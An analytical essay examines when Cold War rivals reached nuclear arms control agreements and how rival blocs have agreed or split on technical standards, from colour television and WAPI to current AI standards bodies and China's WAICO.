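Cameron interprets the nuclear agreements of 1963 to 1972 as joint efforts by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their dominance. The Soviet Union claimed to be leading a world revolution, but it was as conservative as the United States about who should have nuclear weapons. This counts against the idea that a revolutionary government always wants to upset the existing order.

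### Why a freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses, and allow inspections on their territory. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the SALT I interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the two sides relied on satellites to check compliance.

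Coe and Vaynman compare the two proposals because they were so similar. In 1964 American officials believed they could not confirm Soviet compliance without visiting factories. They also privately opposed letting Soviet inspectors into American factories, where the inspectors might learn about warheads and the devices that help warheads get past defenses. By 1972 the United States could count Soviet missile silos and submarines by satellite well enough that it did not need on-site inspections. CIA director Richard Helms said that year that photographic satellites were the primary means of verifying SALT, according to a history in The Space Review.

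The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse a freeze in 1964. The United States then had several times as many intercontinental missiles, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States. American spy satellites had been returning photographs since 1960, but by then they could see more and officials trusted them more. Comparing 1964 with 1972 therefore can't separate the effect of better satellites from the effect of the Soviet Union catching up.

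The 1964 plan would have limited missiles themselves, while SALT I limited the silos and submarine tubes that held them, which satellites could photograph. This change is stronger evidence for Coe and Vaynman, because the need for verification explains it and parity does not.

SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides soon fitted missiles with several. The total number of warheads rose steeply through the 1970s. Trachtenberg is right that this was a poor result for anyone who expected the agreement to end the arms race.

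### The search for advantage in the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty is Trachtenberg's main historical example. In this account, American officials thought Moscow shared their belief that both countries were safer if neither could defend its cities, but Soviet leaders only wanted to hold back superior American technology. The largest Soviet build-up of accurate heavy missiles came after they signed the treaty.

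American motives for arms control were partly self-interested. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons, each based on a different belief about what causes war. People who blame arms industries and military interests want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward a surprise attack want stability, so they try to ban those weapons. Those who blame aggressive governments want advantage, so they seek terms that restrain the enemy more than their own country.

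President Nixon's administration included both of the last two groups. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites. That August the Senate approved the first two sites only after the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard then concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest and began to favor a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level.

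In April 1970 American negotiators offered a limit of one or two missile-defense sites each, and the Soviet Union accepted almost at once. When Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites after all, the Pentagon regretted the offer. It pressed for a ratio of four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for a plan that would have allowed thousands of American interceptors while the Soviet Union kept a single site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. The final treaty allowed each country two sites.

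Laird and Packard still got several things they wanted. The treaty permitted some testing and research, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It also let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The two men could treat the treaty as a pause until American technology and politics improved, while officials at the State Department treated it as permanent. The United States used the withdrawal clause thirty years later.

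Maurer's evidence undermines Trachtenberg's inference that arms control treaties are useless because states use them to seek advantage. Both sides can expect to gain an advantage from a treaty if they disagree about the future or want different things. In 1922 the United States got a 10-to-6 lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, but helped Japan close to home by promising not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Seeking advantage does make a treaty fragile, since a government that regards the limits as temporary will leave when they stop helping it.

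The ABM Treaty succeeded for three decades by the standard set out above. Both governments had wanted larger defenses, but neither built a nationwide system while the treaty was in force.

### The two rounds of INF talks

Satellites could not verify the INF Treaty's missile ban because crews moved the missiles on trucks, often at night. The treaty therefore needed inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had refused for forty years.

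Coe and Vaynman compare the failed talks of 1980–83 with the successful ones of 1985–87. In the first round, they write, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union thought the inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet visitors might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

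Negotiators then looked for a way to reveal less. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 in the same factory as the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was nearly identical. Under the final treaty, American inspectors at the factory gate used an X-ray device to measure the second stage of each missile as it left, so they could tell which missile was inside the container without opening it.

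Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreign inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders overruled him. They had begun to suspect that the army was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment.

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. This is the clearest success in the record because each side gave up modern weapons it had recently deployed at great expense.

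The two rounds of talks don't fit Coe and Vaynman's comparison neatly, though. Much of the American argument over "anytime, anywhere" inspections came in 1987, during the second round. The first round also failed because the two sides disagreed over what to limit, so a better X-ray machine would not have saved it. The United States wanted to abolish the missiles, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep some and to count British and French ones. When an American and a Soviet negotiator privately worked out a compromise in 1982, both governments rejected it.

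The biggest difference between the rounds of talks was Gorbachev's rise to power. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use the INF Treaty as an example of agreement during tense relations, but relations were more tense when the talks resumed than when the leaders signed the treaty in December 1987. They note that Soviet leaders had long feared that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt the system. Gorbachev worried much less about this. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can solve an inspection problem, but weaker evidence that they can do so while the more secretive government is still committed to its old principles.

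### What Soviet cheating shows

The worst violation of the period was of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. The United States had given up its own program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of this work behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the leak until 1992.

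Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is the best case for sceptics of arms control, since it went on for about twenty years while the United States obeyed the treaty. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later said that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the lack of inspections both allowed the Soviet Union to cheat and kept it from learning that the United States was complying.

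The Soviet Union broke nuclear agreements as well. It built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the ABM Treaty. Egel and Vaynman add that it violated SALT II by developing the SS-25 missile and by encrypting data from missile tests. The United States detected and protested these violations, but it still negotiated the INF Treaty before the Soviet Union dealt with the violations in 1989.

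The Soviet Union cheated most on the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could check. Its nuclear violations were much smaller, and American intelligence found them. This suggests that a hostile worldview was not the main cause of cheating, since it should have led to about equal cheating on every treaty. The INF Treaty followed a similar pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it banned while inspectors were present. After inspections ended in 2001, Russia developed a missile that violated the treaty. The comparison is uncertain because undetected violations don't appear in the record. Germ weapons are also much easier to hide than missiles, so a perfectly cynical government would have behaved in much the same way.

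An agreement with a cynical government can still be worth having if it covers something the other side can monitor. The biological weapons case shows only that a signature alone is not enough to rely on.

Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, also points out that American nuclear treaties did not lead to lower military spending, and that presidents often promised new weapons programs to get the treaties approved. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promised large savings, but arms control is also meant to prevent war, and spending figures can't measure whether it does.

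### Why agreements came when they did

The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies throughout the Cold War, so ideology alone can't explain why they agreed to limit nuclear weapons in 1963 and 1972 but failed to agree in 1955 and 1983.

Fear is the most familiar explanation for why ideological enemies have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders won't make painful concessions until they take seriously what could happen without an agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis made leaders take that seriously, and nothing comparable has happened since relations between the great powers worsened again. This explanation fits the hotline and the test ban well.

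The idea that crises lead to arms control fits other dates badly. In August 1961 East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, and within three weeks the Soviet Union had ended the moratorium on nuclear testing. No nuclear crisis on the scale of Cuba came shortly before SALT I. In November 1983 some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise called Able Archer for preparations for an attack, and that same month the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks. Some historians think the war scare alarmed President Reagan, but Weisiger doubts that it or similar false alarms made governments much more willing to negotiate. A leader can also learn from a crisis that threats work.

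Better satellites help explain why the superpowers agreed to SALT I and why it limited silos, but they can't explain the 1987 INF Treaty, which satellites could not verify. Rough parity also helps explain SALT I, since neither superpower would accept a permanent disadvantage. It fits the INF Treaty less well, because the Soviet Union gave up far more missiles than the United States did. Some people in every government are always looking for an advantage, so that motive explains a treaty's terms better than its timing.

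Political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what that country will do. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that this uncertainty often makes an agreement possible, though most people would expect it to prevent one.

Suppose, for example, that a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival is honest and loses 20 if the rival cheats undetected. With intrusive inspections, it gives up 3 in money and secrets, but its total loss if the rival cheats falls to 5. The value of each option depends on how likely the government thinks the rival is to be honest.

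| Chance that the rival is honest | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −3.8 | No deal |
| 50% | −5 | 1 | Deal with inspections |
| 90% | 7 | 5.8 | Deal without inspections |

A government that is almost certain its rival will cheat gains nothing by negotiating. If upheaval abroad raises the chance that the rival will keep its word from 10 to 50 percent, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with strong inspections. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the other path, "hedging", two governments that had trusted each other enough to rely on informal restraint become less sure, so they write the arrangement down and add light monitoring, such as regular reports.

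The INF Treaty is her main example of risking. On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers met in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to accept limits. In memos from late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers had asked similar questions about Reagan, discussing his falling popularity, his party's losses in the midterm elections, and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Each side had been fairly sure that the other was hostile but had become uncertain.

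The effect of uncertainty about a rival is hard to separate, however, from the effect of the rival becoming more willing to agree. Gorbachev made the Soviet Union harder to predict, but he also wanted a treaty more than his predecessors had, so either his intentions or American doubt about them could explain the 1987 agreement. Upheaval is also common, while Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Upheaval can create an opportunity, but leaders still have to want a deal and find a way to verify compliance. Vaynman accepts that agreements also happen in stable times.

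Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty, concludes from Vaynman's book that governments should look for openings during periods of rapid change and mistrust, contrary to what many officials assume. That means preparing proposals before relations improve.

### The end of New START and the Shenzhen statement

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

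Putin offered to keep observing those limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wanted a broader agreement that included China, so Russia's worldview was not the immediate obstacle to keeping the limits. The offer was easier for Putin to make because it did not restore inspections. American intelligence agencies would have had to judge compliance from outside, as they had already been doing since 2020.

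China has long refused talks on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon expects it to reach about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The history of the 1964 freeze suggests that a country that is behind but growing fast will not accept a limit until it has nearly caught up or its rivals offer deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up, and that this would be hard for him.

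On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The nuclear commitments take up two sentences of the full text, which Newsbomb published in Greek translation as *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would discuss how to reduce nuclear risks and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three numbered points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, and limits on the International Criminal Court.

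The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Reagan and Gorbachev used its words about nuclear war in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty. The five recognized nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Those five have discussed nuclear issues regularly since 2010 without agreeing to any limits.

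So far, Shenzhen has produced talks but no restraint, as Trachtenberg would expect. But the three leaders were on better terms than Kennedy and Khrushchev had been a year before the test ban, or than Nixon and the Soviet leadership were in 1972, when American aircraft were bombing a Soviet ally. Their friendlier relations did not bring them closer to a limit on weapons.

China's position showed small signs of movement. Xi called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that his published remarks also left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. The omission may not reflect a change in policy. Chinese and American officials last held a formal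 meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

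## How rival blocs agree or split on technical standards

Rival states have agreed on technical standards far more often than on arms control. When they disagree on standards, the reason is usually that each wants its own design, not that either fears the other will secretly cheat. Whether a state accepts its rival's design depends on what it would lose by doing so and how much it minds the rival gaining more than it does.

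### A game with two standards

Suppose two states are choosing a standard for some new equipment. If both adopt the first state's design, the first gets a payoff of 5 and the second gets 3, because the first already has the factories and patents. If both adopt the second's design, the payoffs are reversed. If each keeps its own, their products don't work together and each gets 1. A state that cares only about its own payoff will accept the rival's design if the rival won't switch, because 3 is better than 1.

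The political scientist Joseph Grieco added concern about relative gains to such games in 1988, according to CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*. In Grieco's formula, a state values an outcome at

V − k × (W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is how much it minds the rival's lead. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing enemies than between allies. A state that adopts its rival's standard values the result at 3 − k × (5 − 3), or 3 − 2k. A split is worth 1, since neither side is ahead. The state therefore prefers a split once k exceeds 1.

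| What the state does | Its payoff | Rival's payoff | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the rival's standard | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Splits, and the rival also loses the wider market | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses, but everyone else adopts the rival's standard | 1 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −7 |

The last row extends the game to more countries. If the rest of the world adopts the rival's standard anyway, refusing leaves the state further behind than giving in would, so the more it cares about relative gains, the more reason it has to accept. This agrees with Snidal's conclusion in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two competitors, or when the original problem isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange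 with Powell and Snidal, Grieco replied that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. For standards, much depends on whether the refusing state can bring enough other countries with it to create a second market.

Compensation can also prevent a split. If k is 2 and the winner hands over slightly more than 0.4 from its gain, for example through cheap patent licenses, the loser does better by agreeing, and the winner still keeps almost 4.6. A lasting split must therefore have a cause other than envy. The parties may be unable to divide the gains, or they may not believe each other's promises. A state may also have a home market so large that going alone is worth more than 3 to it, or it may think the rival's standard would let the rival spy on it.

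Economists say an outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Both agreements in the game are on the frontier. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner found that disputes over broadcasting, radio frequencies, telephone networks and satellites were mostly about which point on the frontier to choose, and that the states' relative power explained the outcomes. In Krasner's account, a powerful state can decide who takes part, move first so that others have to follow, or change the payoffs by linking the standard to another issue.

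Drezner (2005), in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition*, argues that great powers largely determine how far countries' rules converge. Drezner counts governments with large internal markets as great powers, including the European Union. In the 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner distinguishes four outcomes. If the great powers agree and other countries don't much mind, everyone shares a standard. If the great powers agree but many others object, they write the rules in a club of like-minded governments and press the rest to follow. If the great powers disagree, they promote rival standards and recruit other countries to them. If they also disagree with most other countries, governments sign a sham standard and don't enforce it. These categories are useful for sorting cases, but they don't explain why great powers disagree. Ideology, industrial interest and security could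 each be the reason.

### The Soviet Union in ISO

In October 1946, delegates from 25 countries met in London to set up the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Soviet Union took part and was a member when ISO began work in February 1947, a few weeks before President Truman's speech on resisting communism. It had stayed out of the International Monetary Fund, which required members to report their gold and foreign currency reserves, but ISO required no such disclosure. The Soviet delegates wanted Russian to have the same status as English and French, and the other delegates agreed once Moscow offered to do the translations itself.

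Governments had little to fight over in the early standards. ISO's first, in 1951, set 20 degrees Celsius as the temperature at which engineers should measure lengths. With a standard like that, each side's payoff is close to 4, and even a very suspicious state has no reason to worry that a rival will gain a lead.

ISO membership committed the Soviet Union to very little, because ISO standards are voluntary. Comecon, the economic organization of the Soviet bloc, wrote its own standards, and in 1974 its members agreed to make them binding. Soviet membership of ISO therefore shows that ideological enemies will sit on the same technical committees, but not that they will use the same equipment. Sometimes they did use the same equipment. In the 1970s Soviet railways earned Western currency by carrying ISO containers between Japan and Western Europe. The income is enough to explain that decision,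 and ideology did not prevent it.

### Color television

Color television is the best-known case in which Europe did split. In the 1960s European broadcasters could choose among three systems. The American one, NTSC, had been in use since 1953. It carries hue in the timing of an extra wave added to the black-and-white signal, so timing errors during transmission change the colors. West Germany's PAL reverses the timing on every other line of the picture, so the errors largely cancel out. France's SECAM sends two color signals one at a time, on alternate lines, and the television set stores each one until the other arrives.

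In January 1965 the West German government saw no outstanding technical advantage in any of the three color television systems, according to Pfeil's *Der Platz der wissenschaftlich-technologischen Beziehungen im Prozeß der Europäischen Integration*. The government proposed another attempt to make the French and German systems compatible. But President de Gaulle treated SECAM, the French system, as a matter of national prestige and of independence from the United States. On March 19 France told West Germany that it would sign an agreement with the Soviet Union three days later, although a 1963 treaty required the French and West German governments to consult each other. Under the agreement, the Soviet Union would adopt SECAM and help develop it further. An international conference on color television opened in Vienna two days after the signing, so France had moved first in the way Krasner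 describes.

The Western countries did not agree on an alternative. Tony Benn, the minister responsible for British broadcasting, told Parliament during the Vienna meeting that his delegation still had instructions to support the American system, NTSC (Hansard (1965)). RCA, the main developer of NTSC, sent a mobile color studio around Europe, including to the Soviet Union. Time's *Europe* suggested that recent French trade concessions might have influenced Moscow.

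Engineers and officials tried again to agree on a colour television standard in Oslo from June 22 to July 22, 1966. Shortly beforehand, Hood (1966), in *The Colour War*, had called agreement "a fragile hope" because meetings in each of the previous two years had failed. Two American delegates described the Oslo meeting in an interview with Haskett (1967), in *What Happened at Oslo?*. When the chairman of the television group asked which system each country preferred, the countries named four, including a new version of SECAM that France and the Soviet Union had developed together. The chairman suspended the meeting for several days so that delegates could bargain in private. The West Germans said they would need almost a year of consultations at home to change their position, and the British said much the same.

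France proposed a compromise in which every country would stop work on other systems for a year and help perfect the new version of SECAM. If that failed, they would all adopt the existing version. Either outcome would have led to a French system, so the offer did nothing to divide the gains. The group's final report recommended no system.

One of the Americans, George Brown, told Haskett that every country's choice was "political, not technical". Brown was an executive at RCA, which would have profited from NTSC, so he had reason to blame politics for its failure. His colleague Frederick Remley acknowledged that many European cables and relay links could not carry NTSC reliably. That technical obstacle helps explain why Europe did not choose the American system, but not why it split between PAL and SECAM, since both were designed to cope with poor links.

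The contest continued country by country. A Norwegian official told the head of the German company Telefunken that France would consent to a NATO-related contract for Norway only if Norway adopted SECAM, and that Norway had refused. In 1969 an Italian official told West German diplomats that France had offered the head of Fiat a larger stake in the carmaker Citroën if he would support SECAM. Pfeil found both reports in West German government files, so they give only West Germany's account of what France did. West Germany was itself lobbying Italian ministers by then, and its diplomats had begun to count other countries' choices as political gains and losses.

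Industrial interest and French prestige explain the original split between the PAL and SECAM color television standards much better than ideology does. The main quarrel was between two Western allies, France and West Germany. Most of the Soviet bloc used SECAM and most of Western Europe used PAL, but communist Yugoslavia, Romania and China also chose PAL, and Cuba kept the American system it had used before its revolution. The Soviet Union may have gained something from widening a disagreement between NATO members, but seeking that gain would be ordinary power politics rather than ideology.

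East Germany's choice is harder to interpret. It adopted SECAM in 1969 despite West German protests that this would deepen the country's division. SECAM sets showed West German programs only in black and white, and the East German government, which disliked those programs, had reason to welcome this. If the aim was to discourage viewing, it worked badly, because people kept watching and East German factories later made sets that could show both systems in color.

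The split also did fairly little harm. Broadcasters could convert programs from one system to another, though this cost money and reduced picture quality, and manufacturers could build sets that worked with both. Easy conversion reduces the harm from a split but also makes a split more likely. In the game, it might raise the payoff from a split from 1 to 2, and a state would then prefer a split once k exceeded 0.5.

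### WAPI and 5G

WAPI is a Chinese method of encrypting wireless internet connections. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support it. Foreign manufacturers could comply only by working with one of 11 Chinese companies (Ellinger, 2006). The American government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement and sought ISO's approval of WAPI as an international standard.

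China had a good legal reason to seek ISO approval for WAPI, its wireless security standard. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted a rule that governments should base mandatory technical requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist. ISO approval would make a domestic WAPI requirement much easier to defend, but the requirement would look like a trade barrier if ISO approved only the American-backed alternative, 802.11i.

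In February 2005, Chinese delegates walked out of a meeting after ISO moved their proposed wireless standard, WAPI, from a fast track to a slower one (Fleishman, *WAPI Whacked*, 2005). In the final vote in March 2006, only 22 percent of members supported WAPI, while 86 percent supported the rival 802.11i, according to documents described by InformationWeek. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives WAPI's support as eight of 25 members, perhaps because ISO counts the committee's active members separately. China asked ISO to annul the result and accused the American engineers' association behind 802.11i of conspiracy, insults and threats (Redmond Channel Partner, *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle*, 2006).

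Industrial interest clearly mattered, since China wanted to rely less on foreign technology and give its own companies an advantage (Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006)). Both sides also had security concerns. Wi-Fi's original encryption had well-known flaws, and Chinese officials had reason to avoid making the country's networks depend on an American replacement. Foreign companies were reluctant to build in a cipher they couldn't examine, and China did not publish WAPI's cipher until January 2006. Voters cited this lack of openness as a major concern.

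Distrust of WAPI doesn't need an ideological explanation, because a democracy's secret cipher had met the same resistance. In 1993 the American government promoted the Clipper chip, which used a classified cipher and gave officials a way to decrypt calls, and hardly anyone bought it. Still, China's form of government can't have made it easier for foreigners to trust a secret design.

China could not persuade enough other countries to adopt WAPI to create a second market, and the result was a mild version of the outcome in the last row of the table. It kept promoting WAPI, and the China National Body, which represents the country in ISO, declared that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard. Wi-Fi spread in China anyway. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones that supported both systems, and supporting both cost manufacturers little. China submitted WAPI to ISO again but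 withdrew it in 2011.

By the time companies were designing 5G mobile networks, China's market had grown far larger, and the country could more easily have adopted its own standard. It stayed with the shared standard because Huawei and other Chinese companies sold equipment worldwide and held many of the patents in it. Rival companies could also share the gains from a common standard. In 2016, engineers settled a dispute over error-correction methods by using the one Huawei favored for control signals and the one Qualcomm and other companies favored for data. The United States and several allies later excluded Huawei from their networks for security reasons, but they still use the same standard. In 2020, the American government loosened its export rules so that American engineers could keep working with Huawei in standards meetings, because it feared that their absence would leave more of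 the decisions to China.

### The committees that write AI standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote, and most of the experts who write the drafts work for companies, universities or governments. A member proposes a project, a working group prepares a draft, and members comment on it and vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's active members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

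Americans and Chinese have both worked in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, from the start. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, its first chairman worked for Huawei, and its first meeting took place in Beijing in 2018. The American institute is a private body that depends on companies to send people, while China's representative is a government agency that can direct companies and pay for their work. That gives China an advantage in drafting, but it still needs other countries' votes, which it failed to win for its wireless security standard, WAPI, in 2006.

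SC 42 has mostly produced definitions and management procedures. A 2022 standard defines common terms for AI. Another, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company can meet the standard and still release a dangerous model. Standards without such limits are easier to agree on but do less for safety.

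The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. Companies can join and submit proposals, but governments have the final say. The ITU's rules on radio frequencies are a treaty, because a transmitter in one country can drown out signals in another. Its technical standards are voluntary recommendations, but countries with few engineers of their own often adopt them as national rules, so a company whose design the ITU approves may gain customers in Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

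China has been active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which a Chinese official led from 2015 to 2022. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies brought the ITU a new design for the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and engineers objected, partly on the grounds that it would make state control easier, and the ITU did not adopt it. Ideology probably played a bigger part in that dispute than in the ones over color television or WAPI, China's wireless security standard, because the design of a network affects how easily a government can watch and block what people say.

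In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the ITU. It complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and that too many of these bodies promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. These complaints are separate, because a standard that helps Chinese surveillance companies has different supporters from one that would burden all AI developers, and the administration would object to the second even if China had no vote.

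The United States has stayed in the ITU and competed for influence there. At the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, members re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general. They also gave the United States and China seats on the governing council for 2027–2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The 179 member states present agreed by consensus to support developing international AI standards and to promote "secure and interoperable" AI (IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026)). A government could accept that without knowing what the standards would contain, so the disagreements will come when someone has to write them.

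### China's AI organization

China has also created its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of that month (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November there were 38 signatories, according to the Russian website Klerk.ru, which also reported that Russia's formal acceptance took effect on November 26. The organization's council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out.

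Waico's members don't fit neatly into an ideological bloc. They include China, Russia, Cuba and Laos, but also Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. Kenya is a member too, although it helped found the American-led network of AI safety institutes. Most members are developing countries with little AI industry. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined the founders. None of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in November is among the first 37 members either.

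The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)'s first priority is to help members use AI through training, joint research and access to technology, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Its role in standards is less certain. When China first proposed WAICO, a foreign ministry official said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's main functions. A Kazakh government notice, quoted by the news site Zakon.kz, also mentions standardization but restricts WAICO's work to civilian uses of AI. WAICO has not yet issued a standard that competes with one from SC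 42.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, considers it unclear whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. They could do so without any vote. If Chinese companies supply a country's data centers, models and training courses, its engineers will learn Chinese test procedures and formats, and changing later will be expensive. France hoped for something similar when it offered trade and industrial deals along with SECAM. But members could also take Chinese help and keep using ISO standards, which Chinese companies that want to sell in Europe also have reason to prefer.

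By Drezner's classification, this is a club that might one day promote rival standards. Much depends on whether the largest markets join. In October 2026 China invited the European Union, as the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az reported, but the EU had already joined Pax Silica, the American partnership on AI supplies. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also publicly invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). China gave up nothing by making the offer, and the American government, which rejects global governance of AI, was unlikely to accept it.

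### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and write a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The panel covers only civilian uses and does not recommend policies. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and ISO and the ITU remain responsible for technical standards.

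The United States objected even to this panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A yearly summary of research doesn't restrict any American company, so its content can't fully explain the objection. In Krasner's terms, the dispute is over who takes part. The United States and its companies have great influence where the developers of advanced models set the terms, and much less where every country has one vote. China can expect many developing countries to vote with it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, took their side, saying at the Shanghai launch of China's organization that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

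### Why a testing method is easier to share than a limit

In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal divide standards into coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. A shared method for testing AI models, such as a list of questions about computer intrusion with rules for scoring the answers, is mostly a coordination problem.

Keeping to an agreed limit is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments promise to block the release of any model that scores above a certain level. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both keep the promise and 2 if neither does. If one quietly lets its companies release such models while the other keeps its promise, the first gets 6 and the second gets 1. Each government therefore gains 2 by cheating when the other complies.

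Concern about relative gains makes being cheated on a limit much worse. If a government gives its rival's lead as much weight as its own gain (k = 1), keeping its promise while the rival cheats is worth 1 − (6 − 1), or −4. A government negotiating a testing method can see before it signs how far the agreed version favors its rival, and it can ask for something in return, as supporters of Huawei and Qualcomm did over 5G. But under a limit, the rival's lead appears only after it has cheated, when it is too late to bargain over compensation.

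Agreeing on a testing method also leaves each government free to decide what to do about the results, as in the network of AI safety institutes. That freedom is the main weakness of such agreements, because common tests improve safety only if someone acts on the results.

A method that seems harmless in a standards committee may become part of a legal limit a few years later. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. World trade rules also encourage governments to copy international standards into law. A government that opposes limits therefore has reason to fight over methods too, and companies consider this when they decide whom to send to the meetings.

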